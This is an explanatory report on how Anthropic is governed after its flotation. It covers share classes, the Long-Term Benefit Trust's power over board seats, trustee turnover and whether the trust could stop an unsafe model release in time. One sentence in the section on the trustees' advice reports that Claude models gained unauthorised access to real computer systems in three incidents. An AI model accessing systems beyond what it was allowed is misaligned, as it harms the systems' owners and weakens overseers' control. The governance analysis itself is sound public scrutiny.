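Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

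| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
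| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If the founders voted their Class F share against a proposal and every other shareholder voted for it, the proposal would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

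Class F keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic sells, unlike the 50-vote shares in the Harbour Instruments example. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so they have more than 50.1% of the vote. Two charities that own shares have permanently given their votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

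Founder control depends on most of the founders agreeing how to use the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes supported a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would also go in favour, and the proposal would pass.

Before the flotation, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. Anthropic created that third seat in 2023 to give those investors a voice on the board. All three seats now depend on the general vote, so the founders can fill them. After the flotation, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting the extra shares that the underwriters bought, but both hold Class N shares and cannot vote on directors.

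The trust and the founders therefore elect the entire board between them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four-sevenths can't be added together, because they are shares of different things. Only the trust votes for Class T seats, so the founders could not win one even if all the other shareholders voted with them.

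### The designated director

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, describes a special rule for one of the four Class T seats. The trust chooses the person who fills this seat, known as the designated director, but if the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the choice, employees vote on it. The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove the designated director without cause (without alleging misconduct). Zinner's account of the final prospectus also describes the trust electing four directors, with an additional approval requirement for one seat.

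The trust loses only if the committee and the employees both oppose it. The employees do not vote if the committee approves, and if they do vote, their support for the trust overrides the committee's opposition. The rule does not cover the other three Class T directors or a removal for cause.

The employees vote with their Class E shares. In September 2026, when Anthropic was still planning this class, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The founders receive no Class E shares, and employees who leave for a competitor lose theirs.

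The rule matters even though it applies to a single seat. The trust has a free choice of three directors and the founders can elect three, so the designated director holds the deciding vote whenever those two groups disagree. If the designated director began to side with the founders' three on a question the trustees cared about, the founders' side would have a majority of four to three. The trustees could try to replace the designated director, but if the committee refused and the employees agreed with it, the majority would stand. Mowshowitz (2026) probably has this in mind in writing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the trust.

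Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the company's nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's choice of director. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to the Reuters report carried as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The company used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

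An empty seat could also help the founders. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, the chief executive could break a tie on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. If the listed company has kept that rule, a long dispute over the designated seat would leave three directors on each side and give Dario Amodei the deciding vote. The board was already split three to three that month between directors the trust had elected and others, because the trust had left one of its four seats empty.

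There is a case for involving employees, because they know more about the company's conduct than trustees or outside shareholders do, and trustees who had lost touch with the company might remove a good director. But Anthropic's staff share plans give many of the voters a financial stake in the company's growth, which the trustees do not have. The staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 showed how strongly employees may support a chief executive against the people overseeing him. Anthropic's formal employee vote may settle such a dispute in a more orderly way, but it does not make employees any more likely to side with the trustees.

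### Notice or a veto?

On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules the company had not disclosed. Bilanz published the German version of the article as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). A general power to block decisions would give the trustees far more control than a power to choose directors.

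Anthropic itself describes narrower powers. In 2023 it wrote that Class T stock came with "protective provisions", but these only entitled the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, also describe a right to advance notice. In the October 2026 filing, Anthropic says Class T can elect and remove directors but has no other vote on matters that go to shareholders generally.

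The charter in force that month required Anthropic to notify the trust before, for example, it transferred a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of its shares changed hands. According to the LessWrong post, the purpose was presumably to let the trust act through its directors if it disliked the plan. The trust would not have needed to act through them if it had the right to block such a transfer directly.

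The trustees' one real veto under that charter was over converting their Class T share into ordinary stock. Several classes of shareholders also had to approve the conversion by large majorities. These requirements protected the trust's existence, but they gave the trustees no control over the company's products or contracts.

The Journal's description is therefore too strong if it means that trustees can veto a business decision themselves. It is right in a looser sense, because the trustees choose four directors, who can outvote the other three. But those four owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and may disagree with the trustees. The Tata trusts have a stronger right, a veto in the boardroom, though even that has not let them get their way.

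The trustees also have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. In 2023 the company wrote only that it did not expect the trust to intervene in such matters. By October 2026, according to Popular AI, Anthropic's prospectus said explicitly that the trustees had no such authority. They cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, change what Claude refuses to do, or spend more on safety research. The Scott Trust can refuse to approve Guardian Media Group's budget, but Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent power.

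Trustees still advise the company's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The leaders may ignore the advice, but they know that the trustees can replace most of the board. Anthropic (2026) calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and that check consists of the trustees' advice and their power over the board.

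OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has something closer to a veto. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such questions. If there is none, the trustees' influence on a release depends on whether the decision reaches the directors they chose.

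### How the trust can be changed

The original agreement allowed three ways to make important changes to the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

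The third of these attracted most of the criticism, because it let the shareholders overrule the body meant to restrain them. Morley and colleagues defend it as a failsafe against the trustees' own actions. Nobody had tried this structure before, and trustees who abused their position might never agree to give it up. The majority required for an override was to rise as the trust gained power and the company's technology became more capable. Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave no percentages, so readers could not judge how difficult an override would be.

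In early October 2026, Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust. According to the LessWrong post, any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. By the end of the month, 凤凰网 had reported that once the founders' control has ended, the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to leave with the board's approval.

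An 85% threshold is very high for a listed company. Anyone with a little more than 15% of the votes could save the trust. Many small investors never vote, so if the rule counts all shares and not just votes cast, even an unpopular trust would probably survive. The founders' Class A shares are close to a blocking stake. They were about a tenth of the company in October, and since about a third of the stock is non-voting Class N shares, the founders had roughly 14% of the shares that can vote. But this proportion will fall, because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to unaffiliated buyers.

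The trustees could end the trust much more easily by leaving with the board's approval, and a high threshold for shareholders does not prevent this. The trustees choose four of the seven directors, so they might face little resistance if they had lost interest in the job. The Reuters trustees similarly had only to decide to give up one protection, and no outsider could overrule them.

### When the founders leave

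The founders' Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. They may also choose to end their control from ten years after the flotation. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders by decades.

Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust would become the most powerful single voter, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. That expectation somewhat overstates the trust's position, because the limits on the trustees' role in management do not depend on Class F. But no rival could win the general vote with one share, and nobody could win a majority of the board without taking control of the trust or ending it.

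At that stage, the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to the Reuters report. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, but a buyer could win only three seats while the trust exists, so staggering would matter most if both the founders' share and the trust were gone.

Anthropic has also considered what would happen if Class T passed to somebody who did not share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Directors can satisfy that duty easily, so the protection is weak, but many shareholders could at least sue over it. A $2 million stake is enough to sue in Delaware, and at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, that was about 22,500 Anthropic shares, a tiny fraction of the total.

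### What the trustees are told, and what they are paid

The trustees have a separate agreement with the company that, as Morley and colleagues describe it, lets them ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. This right is broader than the right to notice because the trustees don't have to wait for the company to announce a plan. They could in principle ask for the results of a safety test before meeting the directors.

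The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or because the cost would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit to the trust. Both exceptions are sensible, but the company is the first to judge whether a request falls within them. Trustees also have to know enough to ask. The Scott Trust's chair attends Guardian Media Group's board meetings and hears about problems as they come up, which is more useful than a right to request documents about a problem nobody has mentioned.

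Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says they own no equity in the company. Class T pays no dividends, so the trust has no income from its share. Neither the company's 2023 announcement nor Morley and colleagues' account gives a figure for trustees' fees or mentions a permanent staff. The trustees could use their right to ask the company for resources, but that means they may have to ask Anthropic to pay for help in judging it. The Scott Trust has its endowment, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has dividends and its own investment company.

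Anthropic kept the agreement that governs the trust private for more than three years after announcing the trust. It filed that agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to Rijo. Outsiders could then examine the terms on which the trust operates, which largely answered the Journal's complaint about undisclosed rules. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts it filed the same day, as American securities rules allow.

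The LessWrong post had also noted that the charter implied the trust had joined a "Voting Agreement". That agreement was private in early October, but according to the post, it might require the trust to choose directors in particular ways. Such a requirement could reduce the trustees' discretion without changing the number of seats they fill, so the trust agreement may not be the only document that matters.

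### Is the trust powerless on paper?

Morley and colleagues describe the trust as part of a legal structure meant to commit Anthropic to safety and responsibility while letting it make profits for investors. They write that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The lawyers designed the trust to be somewhat independent of the company but to work closely with it, and they also made the trustees accountable. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not ready to offer as a model for others.

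The designers are not neutral, and two of them are at Wilson Sonsini, which also worked on the flotation. Their account is still valuable because they know what the documents were meant to do. There is also a good case for some check on trustees. Fortune (2026) described a law paper arguing that the directors who dismissed Altman harmed both OpenAI's investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. Trustees can make mistakes too, and a company with no way to correct them would be taking a serious risk.

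Critics disagree about what is wrong with the trust. Kahn reports that some say the trust and the founders' special shares leave public shareholders with little say. Others, who worry about safety, fear that the trust has too little power over the founders. Frazier calls relying on five people to use the trust's powers "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees.

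The trust has some power under the rules as they stood after the flotation. The trustees can freely choose and remove three of the seven directors, which would give an investor considerable influence at any company. They can also fill a fourth seat unless the committee and the employees both object. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove any of these directors, and ordinary shareholders would need an extraordinary majority to end the trust.

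The claim that the trust can be defeated is much stronger. The founders need only the designated director's support to win a board vote, and the employees may prevent the trust from replacing that person. The trust's majority is therefore most secure when the employees agree with the trustees, or when the founders do not object to the trustees' choice of director. Both conditions might fail if the trustees wanted to remove the chief executive over a safety dispute. The trustees could protect themselves by choosing a designated director willing to oppose the founders, but they would have to do so before the dispute began.

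The rules on who can sue the trustees give even less protection. Under the original agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The public cannot, although the trust exists largely for its benefit. The company and its investors would have an obvious reason to sue if the trustees interfered too much, but some of them would have gained if the trustees did too little to restrain the company.

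## What Anthropic's trustees have done so far

By Anthropic's count, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elected four directors in its first three years. They formed a majority of the sitting board for only 38 days in the spring of 2026, until one of them resigned. The trust has been short of members since the end of 2023. Much less is known about what the trustees have told the company's leaders in private.

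### The directors

From 2023, the trust could elect one director. In May 2024 it chose Jay Kreps, as Anthropic announced in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Three more directors from outside the company followed.

| Director | Background | When the trust could fill the seat | When the director joined | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | 2023 | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026, seat empty |
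| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | By May 2025 | May 2025 | Serving |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official in Donald Trump's first term | By February 2026 | 13 February 2026 | Serving |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | By February 2026 | 14 April 2026 | Serving |

Anthropic's announcements of new directors don't give the dates the seats opened, so outsiders can only estimate how long the trust took to fill them. It took at least five months to fill its first seat. It gained the right to fill a fourth in February 2026 and did so within about ten weeks.

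The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board about 17 months before the original deadline, which Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who follows the trust, puts at September 2027. But that was only the latest date, and the trust could gain seats sooner if Anthropic raised enough money.

Anthropic also did not make clear who the trust's fourth appointee was. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. A majority required four of the seven directors, but Anthropic had credited the trust with choosing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it wrote that shareholders and the trust elect the board, but did not say which had elected him.

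The LessWrong post by loops concluded by elimination that the trust had appointed Liddell, since Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats filled by ordinary shareholders and Yasmin Razavi held the one that belonged to investors with preferred shares. Kingston first thought so too, but later decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee. Liddell joined in the month the trust gained its fourth seat, which supports the first answer. If Kingston's second answer is right, however, the trust's majority included a founder who is also the company's president, and the trust had never put more than three outsiders on the board. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by identifying the trust's appointees in February.

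### The empty seat

Kreps announced on 22 May 2026 that he had stepped down. The LessWrong post presumes that he had a conflict of interest. Only the trust could replace him, and it had not done so by 7 October, 138 days later. Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed no new director from 26 October, when the prospectus was filed, to 11 November. If the seat was still empty when the flotation closed on 20 November, it had been vacant for almost six months.

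Kreps's departure left six directors. On either account of who the fourth appointee was, the trust had elected three of them and shareholders the other three. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members. That was accurate, because four of the seven authorised seats belonged to the trust, but one of those four was empty, so the trust's directors had only half the votes.

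If the directors had disagreed over releasing a model, and each had sided with the people who elected them, the trust's directors would have won by four to three with all seven seats filled. After Kreps resigned, the vote would have been tied at three to three. The charter in force before the flotation would have allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break the tie, so that one resignation would have reversed the result.

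If the board had voted on dismissing Amodei as chief executive, he would presumably have had a conflict of interest and been unable to break a tie. But a tied motion normally fails, so he would have kept his job anyway. While the seat was empty, the trust's three directors could block a proposal only if Amodei had a conflict, and could pass one only by persuading one of the other directors.

The vacancy may have changed nothing, since directors do not necessarily vote in blocs and there is no public report of a split vote on Anthropic's board. But the timing was unfortunate, because the company was preparing its flotation. It filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, according to Kahn, and amended its charter in September. The trust therefore lacked a majority of the sitting directors for much of the time that the company was deciding how to divide power after the flotation.

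The trustees might reasonably answer that a bad director would have been worse than a late one. Candidates had to be free of conflicts of interest, which is difficult when so many large companies buy from, sell to or compete with Anthropic. Even so, a trust whose main power is to elect directors could have kept a few candidates ready, or asked somebody to serve for a few months. The LessWrong post said more bluntly that the trust should "really get on filling that vacant seat".

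### The trustees

The trust has had nine trustees so far, not counting the Delaware trust company with administrative duties.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | – |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
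| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge on California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | – |
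| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | – |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust did not elect anyone new until Fontaine, who joined 18 months after Matheny left. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, Cuéllar was the only replacement. The trust has not filled all five of its seats since December 2023.

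The shortage matters because the trust had only three members each time Anthropic announced one of the four outside directors. The trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson when Kreps and Hastings joined the board, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when Liddell and Narasimhan did. If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they choose new trustees, two people could have decided each appointment. The founders, or an outsider trying to influence the trust, would presumably rather persuade two people than three.

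Anthropic still has some influence over the trust, though less than it had at first. Of the five trustees Anthropic's board chose, only Shah is still serving. He has had a vote on every new trustee, and the trust consulted Anthropic before electing each one, according to what Anthropic (2026) said when Cuéllar joined.

Anthropic's founders still run the company that their trustees are supposed to judge, whereas a Danish founder who picks a foundation's first board has often died by the time that board has to judge the company. Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked with Christiano at OpenAI, which probably made him a better-informed trustee but perhaps a less detached one.

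### From AI safety to good governance

The trust's purpose has stayed the same, but its members' expertise has changed. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the members as people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The prospectus repeats this list. Fontaine has a background in national security, Bernanke in public policy and Shah in social enterprise. No current trustee has Christiano's background in AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend.

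Kingston quotes an earlier comment by Zach Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of the trust, who thought it might be "quite concerning" if the two AI safety experts had left and people without that background had replaced them. Stein-Perlman also complained that the trust was choosing directors from outside the field. Kingston partly agrees, and thinks the trust may represent foreign policy and economic disruption well but is weaker on the danger that people lose control of AI. He adds that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't mean he has the training to judge a safety test.

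After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic said in January 2026 that the trust's membership reflects how widely AI will affect the world, including in global health and international security. Shah said then that the trust needed people who understood competition between countries. He had given a similar reason for choosing Fontaine, whose experience, according to Anthropic, included the National Security Council and four years on the Defense Policy Board. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said in an Anthropic statement that his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

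This defence is fair but incomplete. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and somebody who has run a large institution may do that better than a researcher. The harms the trustees are supposed to care about also include war and mass unemployment. But the directors they have chosen are not AI safety specialists either. Kreps is an expert in data systems, and the other three are known for their work in entertainment, finance and medicine. Luke Muehlhauser, a director who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, left the board when Kreps joined.

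Dario Amodei, who did research on AI safety before he founded the company, is therefore probably the board member who knows most about it. If he told the board that a model was safe enough to release, the trust's directors and the trustees would need outside advice to challenge him with any confidence.

Two appointments partly address this. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to having to convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology. Kahn reports that Stubbs has also written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research if a model gives different answers to the same question. He is not an alignment researcher, but he can probably judge whether an experiment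 was done carefully.

### Moving between the trust, the company and its customers

Cuéllar was a trustee for about seven months. When he joined, he planned to return to Stanford University that summer to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. In August he instead became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

His move exposed a gap in the trust's protection against self-interest. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, but a senior job at a company about to go public can be worth far more than a trustee's fee, and the company's executives decide who gets one. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to avoid annoying the executives, even without an offer.

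There is no evidence that this affected Cuéllar's decisions, and he was well qualified for the new post, having worked for three presidential administrations and helped lead a group that advised California on advanced AI models. Anthropic may also benefit from an executive who has spent months thinking about its public duties. But he was one of the three trustees when the trust elected Narasimhan, and within about four months he was working for the company whose board he had helped choose. His departure also left the trust with three members again.

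At Bosch, people usually move the other way, from running the company to overseeing it, so they are no longer hoping for a promotion. Anthropic could reduce the risk for future trustees by refusing to hire them for a year or two after they leave the trust. The company would occasionally lose a good recruit, but trustees would have less reason to think about their next job while judging a possible employer.

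Stubbs had a much weaker connection. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he had been the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences until early October. In that role he helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude. He remains on the faculty's AI committee, so he may still advise a customer of the company he oversees. This hardly threatens his independence, because Harvard is a tiny part of Anthropic's business and Stubbs has no shares to profit from. He could also stay out of Harvard's decisions about Claude.

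### Evidence of advice or objection

Anthropic has described the trustees' advice only in general terms. Its January 2026 announcement, for instance, gave no example of advice that had changed a decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases more capable models. The company has revised the policy several times. Under the October 2024 version, the board had to consult the trust before approving any changes. Before going ahead with certain model releases, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy also had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust.

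These rules gave the trustees a chance to object. The public record doesn't show whether they asked for stricter wording and got it, asked and were refused, or approved each draft without comment. Changes to the policy, whether they strengthened or weakened it, are therefore not good evidence of the trust's influence.

Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It later said it was planning an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is also unclear whether the trustees pressed for that review or learned of it only when the public did.

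The trustees' most revealing decision may have been to accept less power for themselves when the flotation limited their choice of the designated director. The limit probably needed the trust's consent, because the trust holds the only Class T share and Delaware law generally gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any charter change that would harm their rights.

If the trust did agree, the trustees may have thought that a check by employees was sensible, or that it was a reasonable concession for keeping their other three seats free of conditions. They may also have been reluctant to delay one of the largest flotations ever. They have not publicly explained their reasons, which would help show how hard they bargain.

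### Secrecy and silence

Critics have complained about the lack of information from the start. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It focused mainly on the terms on which shareholders could overrule the trustees. Anthropic kept those terms private until after the trust had chosen four directors.

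Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic had not made it clear when trustees left. Observers learned of Matheny's and Christiano's departures only after they had left, and some asked the company to promise to announce future departures promptly. Its disclosure has since improved. In 2026 it announced each new trustee, and it announced Bahl's and Robinson's departures on the same day as Cuéllar's arrival. But after trust appointees had become a majority, Kingston noticed that Anthropic's main page about the trust still described its power to elect a majority as a future power.

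Trustees who have left speak well of the company. Bahl said in January that she had been impressed by how seriously its leaders approached safety, and Robinson said the company remained in the hands of people who cared deeply about its mission. Both had served for more than two years and knew far more than any outside critic. But Anthropic published their comments in its own announcement, where a departing trustee would not normally complain. No trustee is known to have resigned in protest, which is somewhat better evidence of goodwill than the compliments, because a trustee with a serious objection could have made it public when leaving.

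The public record doesn't show how much the trustees do. They may be silent because they agree with the company, which would be unsurprising since its leaders helped choose them and both have the same stated purpose. They may be arguing effectively in private, as a controlling trust should if it wants executives to speak frankly. Or they may be paying too little attention to find anything to object to. All three would produce the same record of occasional new directors, friendly statements and no open disputes.

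The vacancies are some evidence for the third explanation. The trustees are responsible for filling seats on both the board and the trust, and they were slow to do it. A trust can still advise well while short of members, and trustees may recruit slowly because they have full-time jobs elsewhere. But each empty seat left fewer people to do the work that outsiders can't see.

Anthropic's trustees could answer some of these doubts without revealing secrets, as Uffe Ellemann-Jensen did for the Reuters trustees in his interviews. They could report once a year how often they met, whether they had asked for outside expertise, and whether the company had refused them any information. They could also publish, after a delay, their advice on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, including any advice the company rejected.

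## Can a power to appoint directors stop a dangerous decision in time?

Anthropic's trustees have had no public dispute with the company, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose management plans to release a powerful new model 21 days after finishing its safety assessment. The trustees read the assessment and think the model is unsafe. They elect four of the seven directors but cannot give the company orders. They would probably stop the release if all four directors agreed with them, but they could easily fail if they had to replace even one.

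### Who decides on a release

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the release can go ahead, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board can overrule them, but if the directors do nothing or split evenly, an approved release goes ahead.

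The trustees can veto a release in only one situation, when management's case relies heavily on the argument that the model adds relatively little risk because other companies' systems pose much the same dangers. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, in which the company sets out its assessment, so the trustees can block the release just by withholding approval.

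However, this veto is easy to avoid. Management writes the report, so executives who expected a refusal could base their case on the model's safeguards instead. The veto is also set out in a policy the company has revised several times, not in its charter. Sharma asks who would make sure management got the approvals before going ahead.

In the example, management relies on its safeguards, so the trustees have no veto, but they may hear of the plan early. KSL reported that the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust elected Narasimhan and probably Liddell, so the trustees could question two directors who already follow such decisions.

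### Counting the votes

If all seven directors vote, four must vote against the release to stop it. If the three directors whom the trust did not elect all support the release, the four whom the trust did elect must all vote against it.

| The trust's four directors | Result | What the trustees can do next |
|---|---|---|
| All four oppose the release | The board stops it, 4–3 | They have won |
| Three oppose it and one abstains | A 3–3 tie, so the release goes ahead | Try to persuade or replace the one who abstained |
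| Three oppose it and one freely chosen director supports it | The release goes ahead, 4–3 | Replace that director |
| Three oppose it and the designated director supports it | The release goes ahead, 4–3 | Try to replace the designated director, which the nominating committee and employees can together prevent |

The trustees lose the vote if even one of their four directors sides with management. If each director had a 90% chance of agreeing with the trustees, independently of the others, all four would agree about 66% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to 41%. Real directors discuss the evidence, so their votes would not be independent, but a majority of one still leaves little room for honest disagreement.

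Because of the designated seat, the trust has an uncontested choice of only three of the seven directors. If the trustees could not replace the director in the designated seat, they would need a vote from one of the three directors they did not elect. They could get one, since in October 2026 one of those three was Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital and not a founder. But the founders can now decide who holds that seat, so a director who voted against them might not keep it for long.

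### Counting the days

The table gives a quick and a slow estimate, in days, for each step the trustees would have to take if one of their directors supported the release.

| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn of the plan and study the evidence | 3 | 7 |
| They try to persuade management and the directors | 4 | 14 |
| They find a new director | 1 | 138 |
| They remove the old director and elect the new one | 1 | 7 |
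| The new director studies the evidence and the board votes | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 176 |

These figures are guesses, except for the 138 days, which is how long Jay Kreps's seat on Anthropic's board had been empty by 7 October 2026. On the quick estimate, the trustees would stop the release with a week to spare. If the trustees wanted to replace the designated director and employees had to vote, even a one-week vote would use up all 21 days. On the slow estimate, the model would have been on sale for about five months before the new board voted.

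Novo Nordisk's foundation took about as long as the slow estimate to change the company's board, even though no shareholder could outvote it. Its chair began attending the company's board meetings on 16 May 2025, and shareholders elected the new board on 14 November, 182 days later. The last stage alone, from the announcement that the directors were leaving to the shareholder meeting, took 24 days, longer than the whole period before the release in the example.

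The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's trust. The Danish foundation was reorganising a company with no deadline, and it had to wait for a meeting of all the shareholders. Delaware law lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, and the trust holds the only share in its class, so it could perhaps remove a director in an afternoon. But talks between the two boards took up most of the time at Novo Nordisk, and Anthropic's trustees would also need to talk to their directors before dismissing one.

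Acting quickly is also risky. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a staff revolt brought him back in four days. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to announce a director's removal within four business days, so its staff and investors could react before the new board had met.

In the first week, the trustees would do better to ask their four directors for a short postponement. A director who doubts that a model is dangerous might still agree to another month of tests, which would give the trustees time to find a new director if they needed one. This works only if all four are willing to listen, which depends on whom the trustees chose months or years earlier.

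If the trustees hesitated, few outsiders could make them act. Sharma reports that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if together they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The stake would be worth roughly $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gave before the flotation, with about a third of the shares carrying no votes. The company, the founders' company and the trustees can also sue, but a court case would be unlikely to finish within three weeks.

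### How the older trusts differ

Anthropic's trust has less control over its company than the older bodies do over theirs.

| | Scott Trust | Bosch's Industrietreuhand | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What right does it hold? | Appoints the editor and can appoint and remove all of GMG's directors | Fills half of the supervisory board, whose chair can break ties | Elects all the directors whom shareholders choose | Elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to challenge |
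| Who picks its members? | Its own board | Its own partners | Its own board, as is usual in Denmark | Its own trustees, after giving the company notice |
| What are they told? | Its chair attends GMG's board, and the editor sits on the trust's board | Partners include current and former managers | Its chair also chairs the company | Trustees can ask for information and get notice of some major actions |
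| What can they do if they disapprove? | Refuse a plan or budget, block a sale, or dismiss the editor or directors | Replace its half of the board, which can then replace the managers | Replace the directors at a shareholder meeting | Give advice, replace directors, or refuse a Risk Report that relies on rivals' risks |
| Who can overrule them? | Nobody outside the trust, except a court | No other shareholder has enough votes | The Danish regulator, if they break the law or the charter | The committee and employees together over one seat, and 85% of ordinary shareholders once founder control ends |

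One important difference is that the Scott Trust could use its endowment to replace income lost to a delay, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to ask directors to approve a delay at the company's expense.

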